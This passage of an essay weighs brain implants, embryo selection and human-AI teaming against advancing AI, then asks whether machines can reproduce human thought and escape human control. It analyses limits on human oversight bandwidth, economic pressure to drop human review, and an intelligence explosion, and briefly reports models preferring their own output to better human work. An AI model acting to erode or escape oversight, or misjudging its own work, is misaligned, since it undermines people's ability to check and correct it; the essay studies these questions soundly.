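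Writing information into the brain has gone less well than reading it out. One approach to blindness sends signals from a video camera to electrodes in the eye. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reports that after decades of work every patient with such an implant was still legally blind, and that the main companies behind the approach had closed. Implants with narrower aims have done better. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites one that improved its user's control of a robotic arm by providing a sense of touch, and stimulators for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease that respond to the state of the brain.

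Nobody has written a skill into a brain, and Jiang explains why it would be difficult even with perfect electrodes. A pianist's skill depends on their own hands, muscle control, hearing and years of correcting errors. Copying the activity pattern from a pianist's cortex into another person would work only if it happened to fit that person's hands and habits. Stimulation might speed up practice, but the body would still need some. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas, which don't depend on muscles, might be easier to write.

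Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, plans to reach neurons through molecules and ultrasound, and hopes to avoid surgery on brain tissue. It came out of secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million. The company thinks about the work "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). OpenAI says in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it invested because technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. By October Merge Labs had not announced which applications it would offer. A smaller rival, Bridge Neurotech, wants to build a wearable ultrasound device that needs no operation.

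Functional ultrasound detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, puts the effective time resolution at one to two seconds, long enough for a fast typist to strike 10 to 20 keys, although the scanner can produce an image every 200 to 500 milliseconds. The scanner can distinguish points about a tenth of a millimetre apart, so each reading could still carry a lot of information, but ultrasound would be a poor way to follow quick decisions one by one.

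The Centre for Future Generations reviewed the whole field in October 2026. Its report, RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), concluded that no interface on the market had robustly raised anyone's abilities beyond the normal human range under real-world conditions, regardless of how it was marketed. The report separates augmentation from treatment and rehabilitation, which account for nearly all the successes so far. It does identify visible pathways to augmentation, and was written to help policymakers recognize when someone achieves it.

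### Ten bits per second

Many supporters of brain implants believe that people think faster than they can type. In *Phase Lock*, the technologist Pugnet (2026) calls the mismatch between people and AI "the bandwidth problem" and expects people to lose their say over machines unless a faster connection solves it. Elon Musk founded Neuralink for much the same reason. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within about five years.

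Zheng and Meister think that the mind itself is slow. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, whether people are typing, playing video games or memorising. To get this figure, they count the different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variation that makes no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. There are dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second.

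Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information at such low rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any movement required. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising binary digits over five minutes is about 5 bits per second.

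The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The same review lists 28 to 45 for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects, 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages. The difference between the last two probably comes more from how predictable each study assumed language to be than from listening and speaking themselves. But the senses take in about a billion bits per second, so the gap would hardly change even if the figure of 10 were off by a factor of five.

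From these measurements, Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes he used, and that he could just as well use a telephone. We can also compare implants with older methods by using their conversion of 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character. They cite the speech implant in the table, and the goal of 140 words a minute comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

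| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for restored speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Recommended speed for spoken narration | 160 | 13.3 |

If Neuralink reaches its goal, its users will be able to talk at about normal speed. That would be a remarkable medical achievement, but it wouldn't make them faster than people who can already speak.

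*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an objection to this estimate from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. They may well be right, and an implant that used those signals might let a person operate a complicated robot body very skillfully. But supervising an AI system is mostly deliberate thought, so the lower figure is the relevant one for keeping control of AI.

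Jiang raises a separate possibility. All the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that no one has yet tapped. He considers this an open empirical question but expects diminishing returns. A device can certainly record more than 10 bits per second. Paradromics, another implant company, measured over 200 in its own benchmark, but warned that the result might not carry over to other uses. The recorded signal includes words the person considered and rejected, actions they were about to cancel, and moods. Someone still has to pick out what the person means to say, and if the user does this, the rate falls back towards the speed of deliberate choice. Software can speed up the text by guessing the rest of a sentence and offering it for approval, but the added words come from the software.

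The estimate also implies a limit on human oversight. At 10 bits per second, a supervisor can make about one choice among a thousand options every second, which adds up to 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, those choices can reduce the variety in a machine's behavior by at most that amount, unless the supervisor chooses something that does further regulating itself. A short instruction can still lead to a great deal of activity. But if Zheng and Meister are right, a better connection to the brain would not raise the daily total by much, and a supervisor overseeing a thousand copies of a machine would have to divide the 288,000 bits among them.

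### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection changes who is born without altering the brain's wiring. In fertility treatment, doctors usually have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each one and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait such as intelligence. The parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

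The average IQ gain from choosing the best of several embryos is the product of two numbers. The first is how many standard deviations the best embryo tends to lie above the average, which is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The second is the standard deviation among embryos in the part of IQ that the score can predict. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed this was 7.5 IQ points, which would require a far better score than anyone had. On that assumption, choosing the best of two embryos adds 4.2 points on average, the best of ten 11.5, the best of a hundred 18.8 and the best of a thousand 24.3, so each tenfold increase in embryos adds less than the one before.

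Real scores have been weaker, although they are improving. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, based on genetics research from 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points with the scores of the time, with a ceiling of 9 for methods that use common genetic variants. A sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, put the upper bound at 6 points. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a newer score that explains 16.4 per cent of the differences in fluid intelligence test results among people in the UK Biobank, a large health database.

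Comparisons between siblings are the better test of such a score, because siblings share a home and parents, and embryos from one couple are siblings too. The developers of the new score tested it on 4,642 sibling pairs. Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* quotes an association within families of about 0.45, after the developers corrected for the shortness of the intelligence tests. By the formula above, choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain about 7 points. The score kept only 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans, which would reduce the gain to about 5 points. The company that sells the score has not disclosed all of it, but a benchmark built from public data gave similar results.

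Seven points is about half a standard deviation, which would be noticeable across a population but hard to notice in one child. It is also far less than the enhancement Yudkowsky and Soares propose, which would take people beyond the best scientists in history. Customers cannot easily check what they are buying, because there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be and little compels companies to name the studies behind their services, according to Live Science (2026).

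More embryos would help somewhat. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes the hope of making eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, which would remove the present limit on the number of embryos. Selection could also continue across generations, and Shulman and Bostrom expected large effects only in that case. They thought the impact over the 50 years after 2014 would be significant but probably not drastic.

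Even with a perfect score for choosing embryos, the children would still need time to grow up. A child from an embryo chosen today will be born in 2027 and finish university around 2049. That wait is more than five times as long as the time since the first chatbot with a mass audience appeared in late 2022. Five generations of selection, at 25 years each, would take 125 years. If laboratories learned to produce several generations in a dish, parents could skip the wait between generations, but the last generation would still have to grow up.

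### Working with AI tools

People can use AI tools without having surgery or waiting a generation, and more than a billion already do. It is harder to tell what the person adds, because a doctor with a diagnostic program may do better than the same doctor alone but worse than the program alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared human-AI teams with whichever of the two did better alone. It pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, using a method registered in advance. On average, the teams did worse than the better partner by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding the AI improved the result when the humans were better alone, but adding the humans made it worse when the AI was better.

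A person who tries to help a program can make its results worse. Suppose a program gets 90 cases out of 100 right and its human partner overrules it in 15. In 5 of these the program was wrong and the human corrects it, but in the other 10 it was right, so the team gets 85 right. To improve on the program's results, the human has to know when it is wrong, and that gets harder as its errors become rarer and less obvious.

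The experiments in that review used AI systems much weaker than today's, so its average is out of date. The pattern behind the average is more worrying for supporters of augmentation, because each improvement in AI moves more tasks from the group where teams gained to the group where they lost. This isn't inevitable, since teams can learn to divide the work better, and many of the experiments gave people little chance to practise.

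Studies of programmers show how quickly the effect of AI tools can change. In a trial published in July 2025, the evaluation group METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

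The next obstacle is the time it takes to review code. Suppose a developer spends half an hour checking each proposed change, so that eight changes take four hours a day. If colleagues with AI tools send sixteen, checking them takes the whole day, and at thirty-two the firm must hire more reviewers, accept quicker reviews or let some code through unread. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found a similar gap later in the process. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent.

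### When chess players stopped helping their computers

Chess offers the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. In 1993 Vernor Vinge suggested tournaments for teams of humans and computers. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In June 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines had removed most of his advantage.

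A 2005 online "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any mixture of humans and machines, gave strong evidence that people still added something. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers against a field that included grandmasters with computers. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov credited the win to their skill in directing the machines. He also reported that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

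By the 2010s the advantage of human-computer teams over computers alone was harder to see. Kevin Kelly, in *The Inevitable* (2016), reported that the teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle tournament and computers alone won 42. These totals depend on how many of each entered and whom they played, so they don't prove that the teams were stronger, though they are often taken as proof. In December 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which had learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, with no human chess knowledge supplied by programmers, played 100 games against the leading program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72.

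Correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider a move and may use any program, now provides the best evidence on whether people can still improve on chess programs. Nearly all top-level games end in draws. A player who could reliably improve on the computer's choices should win more often, unless play is already so strong that better moves would rarely produce a win. Nobody seems to have run the decisive experiment, a long match between a human-computer team and the same program alone on the same hardware. The human contribution was clear in 2005, doubtful by the middle of the 2010s and too small to detect by the early 2020s. By those dates, people remained useful for between 10 and 20 years after the best machine overtook the best human.

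Chess suits machines because the rules never change and everyone agrees what winning is. In a company or a government, people also decide what is worth doing, and they could be needed for that work for longer. But the amateurs of 2005 also decided which machine to trust, which programs could not yet do for themselves.

### Why a faster machine makes the human part expensive

Suppose that a job takes ten hours, and that a person has to do one of them, perhaps to set the goal and approve the result. Machines speed up the other nine hours by 100 times, to 5.4 minutes. The job now takes about 65 minutes, which makes it 9.2 times faster. In general, if people do a share h of the work and machines do the rest s times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

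1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

With h = 0.1 and s = 100, the speedup is 1/0.109, or about 9.2. If machines also did the human tenth at the same speed, the job would take six minutes, 100 times faster than without them. The same limit applied to Licklider, who kept 15 per cent of his work for himself.

| Share of the work that people do | Speed-up with machines 100 times faster | Speed-up with machines 1,000 times faster |
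|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| None | 100 | 1,000 |

In the ten-hour job, the person's work took a tenth of the time at first and 92 per cent of it once the machines had sped up. If the firm then buys machines that are ten times faster again, it speeds up the job by only 8 per cent. If it keeps its current machines and has them do the person's work too, the job goes almost 11 times faster. As machines improve, more of the remaining gain comes from removing people.

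The releases that Demirer, Musolff and Yang counted fit the same formula. If coding made up about 36 per cent of the work, making it 2.8 times faster and changing nothing else should raise releases by 30 per cent. The rest of the work would be tasks such as deciding what to build, testing and reviewing. This is only an illustration, since 2.8 was the largest effect they found, but it suggests why a firm with excellent coding tools would next try to automate review.

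The machine often doesn't have to wait for the person, though the calculation assumes it does. A supervisor can approve some jobs while machines work on others, and a firm can hire more supervisors. If each approval takes an hour, ten supervisors can approve ten jobs an hour. This raises total output, but each job still takes an hour of human time, and that delay matters in a fast market, a cyberattack or a war. Supervision also becomes expensive as machines multiply, because every new supervisor needs a salary, while running another copy of a program requires only hardware.

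Firms have reasons to keep people involved. Customers may demand it, the law may require it, and a check that prevents a disaster is worth the time it takes. Suppose that an unnoticed error does as much harm as 500 hours of delay, and that a reviewer who spends an hour on each job always catches it. If the machine makes such an error once in 100 jobs, each hour of review saves five hours on average. If it errs only once in 1,000 jobs, the same hour saves half an hour, and a firm that makes this comparison will drop the review. The review would remain worthwhile only if the harm from the worst error grew as fast as errors became rarer. That might well happen as machines take on more important work, but a firm can measure its error rate every week, while it may learn how harmful the worst error is only after making it.

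## Can machines reproduce the computational structure of human thought?

A firm can take people out of a job only if a machine can do their share of it. That share often consists of setting goals and judging results, and the case that machines will learn to do this too starts from a claim about what thinking is:

1. Human thought is information processing.
2. Its abilities come from how the brain organises that processing, and the material matters only because it carries the organisation.
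3. Engineers can give other materials the same organisation.
4. Companies and governments have strong incentives to do so.

Therefore, technology will come to have the abilities of human thought.

Philosophers and engineers call this organisation the computational structure of cognition when they describe it separately from the tissue that carries it out. The conclusion also assumes that reproducing this structure in a machine would be worth the cost. Physicists can turn other metals into gold in a particle accelerator, but despite the demand for gold, nobody makes it that way because the process costs far more than the gold is worth.

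### Functionalism and universal computers

Some researchers take the claim about information processing literally. In Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a chief technology officer at Google, says that brains are computers and mostly compute predictions. But if computing only means turning inputs into outputs, a thermostat also computes. The claim that organisation matters and material doesn't is more disputable.

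That claim is a version of functionalism, which Hilary Putnam and other philosophers developed in the 1960s. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to distress and attempts to get away. On this view, an octopus could be in pain even though its nervous system is very different from a human's, and so could a suitable machine. The argument about technology requires only the weaker claim that two systems which organise information processing in the same way can do the same things. Someone who believes that only living tissue can feel pain could still accept this.

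Information can be copied from one material to another. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (Adleman, 2024) gives the example of the smallpox genome, a sequence of about 185,000 letters that exists both in DNA and in computer files. In the 1990s, the laboratory of its author, the computer scientist Leonard Adleman, had a machine that made DNA molecules from short sequences he typed in. But storing information, as a book stores Hamlet's soliloquy, is much easier than reproducing a process, such as the thinking needed to discuss the soliloquy.

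Two results from the 1930s are often cited to show that computers can reproduce the process too. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can work out anything that a person could work out by following definite rules with pencil and paper. Alan Turing also proved that a single universal machine can do the work of any other, given the right instructions. Neither result is about brains, so applying them to thought requires the further assumption that a computer can simulate the brain's physics as closely as necessary. Known physics offers no clear exception to this assumption, but neither result proves it.

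Universality also sets no limit on the time or computing resources a computation may need, and David Deutsch's argument that people can match any machine has the same gap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simplified model of a mouse brain takes about 10¹⁴ operations for each second of activity. A person could carry out the same program by hand, but at one operation a second, simulating one second of the mouse's brain activity would take about three million years.

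The hardware for simulating a human brain may be less of a problem. If each human neuron took as much computation to model as a mouse neuron, 86 billion of them would need between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is within the range of the fastest supercomputers. Human neurons may well need more. Zanichelli and colleagues expect memory and the speed at which processors exchange data to be tighter limits than arithmetic.

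### From human-level machines to superintelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would have at least human-level intelligence. An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

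Chalmers concludes only that this will happen "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. His argument therefore leaves open whether people will choose to build such machines. He thinks the most important remaining doubt about the emulation argument is that something non-physical might affect how the brain works. He finds little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

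Chalmers's argument for going beyond human-level intelligence relies on "extendible methods", which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't one, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation isn't clearly one either, because a more exact copy of an average brain is still average, although it might run faster. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution qualify. If engineers reach human level with a learning algorithm, for example, they can then improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

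The step from there to superintelligence is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps produce the next. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations multiply intelligence almost 14,000 times. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns among the most promising objections, and no general principle rules them out.

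In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he says that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core altogether.

### Copying a brain

Emulation is the only existing approach that aims to reproduce the structure of human thought as it is. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which has to match a brain's outputs but not their internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, the model would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

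An emulation starts from a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers make a connectome by preserving a dead brain, imaging it in very thin layers and tracing each neuron from layer to layer. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes a map published in September 2026 that covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with 124 million connections. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images.

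| Animal | Neurons | Most complete wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times over |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre with about 16,000 cells, 104 of them fully proofread |

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), says that the model's neurons are highly simplified, learning is largely missing, and the fly's vision hardly affects its behavior. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that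 the brain model only sends something like "go forward" or "turn left" to a simulated body that can already walk. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence, because its model includes the nerve cord and the researchers trained no part of it. They simulated 172,433 neurons with settings from an earlier published model. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turned activity in the leg motor neurons into steps. The simulated fly found its way around walls to 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18 per cent. When they replayed the original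 leg commands with the senses switched off, the fly reached 2 per cent.

Much simple behaviour therefore seems to follow from the wiring, but not all of it does. In the model, a smell activated 68 per cent of the cells that flies use to learn odours, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. The researchers corrected this by reducing one class of connection to 15 per cent of its strength. The signal for an escape jump also failed to reach the motor neuron that triggers the jump, because the model lacked an electrical junction that helps carry the signal in a real fly.

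Liu (2026) gives another reason for caution in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* A connectome doesn't show how excitable each neuron is, so modellers have to choose those settings. If they choose settings that make the real wiring work, shuffled wiring may lose only because the settings don't suit it. In one model of fly learning, the real wiring beat a shuffled version by 0.09 in memory accuracy when Liu tuned each separately. The real wiring lost by the same amount when Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from living flies. But a circuit that tracks the fly's heading needed its real wiring in every test. Minnick and colleagues used the same settings for both of their networks, so the choice of settings might explain part of the difference they found, though nobody had tuned those settings for navigation.

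Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a brain cost about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects new methods to map a whole mouse brain for $100 million, or about $1.43 per neuron, and suggests that today's readers may live to see a human brain running on a computer. At $1.43 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $123 billion.

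Recording the activity of living neurons may be harder than mapping dead ones. Researchers have not yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell precision, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer neurons' behaviour from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably. A faithful emulation of a human brain is probably decades away, if it comes at all.

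### Designing a mind or training one

For decades many AI researchers tried to write down the rules of thought. In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika recount that explicit rules worked well for calculating rocket trajectories and payrolls, but badly for recognising objects or understanding simple sentences, tasks for which nobody knows an exact procedure. Engineers now specify much less of an AI system. They still choose how its artificial neurons connect and how those connections change with experience, but training determines the rest.

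A language model trains mainly by predicting the next word in text that people have written. Being able to do arithmetic helps to predict the last line of a worked sum, so training favours any internal process that gets the sum right. It doesn't have to be the process that people use. Even two people may add 47 and 38 differently, one by adding the units and carrying the one, the other by adding 40 to 47 and taking away 2. Their correct answers would not show which method each of them used.

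A diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, so it is very hard to reconstruct a particular person from their writing. The missing information is a much smaller obstacle to giving a machine human abilities, because the machine can use any method that gives good answers.

### Do trained models become more like brains?

Training might still lead machines to the brain's own methods if there are only a few good ways to represent the world. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models grow more alike as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Researchers test this by checking whether two models represent the same things as similar. For example, a model trained on photographs and one trained on text might both place a dog closer to a wolf than to a teapot.

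Recent results are mixed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that newer language models' similarity to a fixed vision model stopped rising as the language models became more capable. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) found that models trained on EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp, grew more alike as they got better at decoding it. However, their resemblance to video and language models was only modestly greater than in a control that shifted the data in time.

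The best vision models predict human brain activity well, but they often fail a stricter test of similarity to the brain. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. They used a common method that predicts a brain region's activity from a weighted sum of a model's internal signals. The best models predicted this activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. But models with very different designs did about equally well, which suggests that the test is too easy. Each brain region also has its own pattern of similarity to the other regions, which is very stable from person to person. Even the top models often failed to reproduce this pattern.

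*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports that a language model's signals predicted brain activity better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons. The signals did not also beat stricter controls, such as the same signals shifted in time, in any of those 196. The method could detect real similarity, because it found some between separate recordings of brain activity. Jia's result applies only to the models and recordings in the study. Still, nobody has shown that trained models share the computational structure of human thought, and the evidence has looked weaker as controls have improved.

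### Matching what thought does

Machines could put human control at risk just by matching what human thought can do, even if they don't resemble brains. A program that finds software flaws faster than any person has the same effect on a company's security however it works inside. Chalmers also measures intelligence by behaviour, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

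A faithful copy of a brain's structure would have all of that brain's abilities, including those nobody had thought to test. Without such a copy, only tests across many kinds of work can show how far a machine matches people, because a machine that matches them on a thousand tasks may fail on the next one.

### What machines could do by December 2026

In mathematics, AI systems have gone well beyond the human work they learned from. In October 2026 OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any set of yes-or-no answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination of 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts. The hypothesis was that the time any method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, and computer scientists had relied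 on it to argue that many other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic described a separate refutation whose core algorithm its model had found with no human input.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, followed in November with the help of AI. At the start of December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). Two days later, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*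 (GeekRadar, December 2026). Some of the work still involved people. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, December 2026) credits the mathematician Carlo Pagano with guiding the AI agents that proved that result in number theory.

Results in physics are similar. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions.

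Epoch AI, a research group, found much weaker performance when it tested six recent models on its own everyday work. None of them met the standard it expects of its staff on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

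Part of the difference may come from the models, since the companies used unreleased ones for the December proofs. But the tasks also differ. For a conjecture or a calculation, it is clear exactly what would count as an answer, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. There is no such check for whether a report has picked out the right findings. Machines have therefore matched or overtaken experts at some of the hardest intellectual work when someone has defined the problem well. They are less reliable at deciding what is worth doing and judging whether the result is good, which Licklider wanted to leave to people.

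### Objections to machine thought

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem by Kurt Gödel proves minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument. Gödel showed that for any set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, one can construct a statement G that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules are consistent, G is true but the rules can't prove it. Lucas inferred that a mathematician can see that G is true while a machine bound by the rules cannot.

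The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that G is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a machine following the rules can prove that too. To know that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could tell that for rules complicated enough to describe a human brain. Chalmers adds that even Penrose thinks the brain works by physical processes, which engineers might one day use in a machine. If Lucas and Penrose were right, people would have a lasting advantage in mathematics, which might help them keep some control. But in late 2026 machines were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so any such advantage is hard to find even in mathematics, where it should be greatest.

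In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. Searle argued that a computer running a program also gives answers without understanding them. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

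Ned Block made a related point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the example shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. Neither philosopher's objection would help people keep control even if it were correct, because both grant that the machine behaves as well as a person, and such a machine could defeat people in a war without understanding its orders.

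An objection by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith would matter more. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, that we cannot model mathematically well enough to reproduce on a computer. They think training on data doesn't solve the problem, because such systems keep changing and past data are never a representative sample of what comes next. If they are right, machines will always fail at open-ended work in a changing world, and people will keep an important advantage.

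Landgrebe and Smith's argument is strongest against emulation, but even there it may set too high a standard. Meteorologists can't predict the weather on a given day next year, yet their models produce realistic weather. Likewise, an emulation would have to behave as a brain might, without predicting exactly what a particular brain will do next. A trained machine doesn't have to model the brain at all. People also have to learn from a limited past and act in a changing world, so these limits alone can't put a task beyond every machine. Epoch AI's results fit what Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but they also fit a technology that is still improving.

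Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, argue that intelligence involves much more than logic and calculation. They say supporters of the singularity ignore human characteristics such as curiosity, intuition, emotion, purpose, values, judgment and humour. As evidence that AI will never entirely replace people, they describe how astronomers nearly missed the gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. A glitch caused an automated program to overlook the signal at one detector, and the event was discovered only because a scientist, Reed Essick, went through the data himself. This example is a good reason to have had people check that program, but it is weak evidence about what later programs can do.

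The items on Logan and Braga's list also differ in how much they matter for control. A machine could run a power grid or win an election campaign without enjoying a joke. Judgment matters more, and on this Epoch AI's findings suggest people still have an advantage. Purpose is harder to assess. A machine with no aims of its own might be easier to control, but people give a machine an aim whenever they set it a task, and it may pursue that aim very effectively without caring about it as a person would.

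## Would machines that think as well as people escape human control?

A machine could do everything that human thought can do and still be under human control. Pocket calculators surpassed people at arithmetic decades ago, yet they still add only the numbers someone enters. An argument that machines will escape human control must therefore also show that they would stop depending on people, that people would be unable to check or correct them, that they would have no motive to accept correction, and that laws and institutions would fail to restrain them.

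These premises don't follow from one another. An adult who no longer needs her parents' money may still do as they ask, and a hospital manager who can't understand a surgeon's reasoning can still fire the surgeon.

### What software can do that a brain cannot

Training a human expert takes years, and nobody can copy the expert afterwards. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, retrain it quickly for new tasks and run it without rest.

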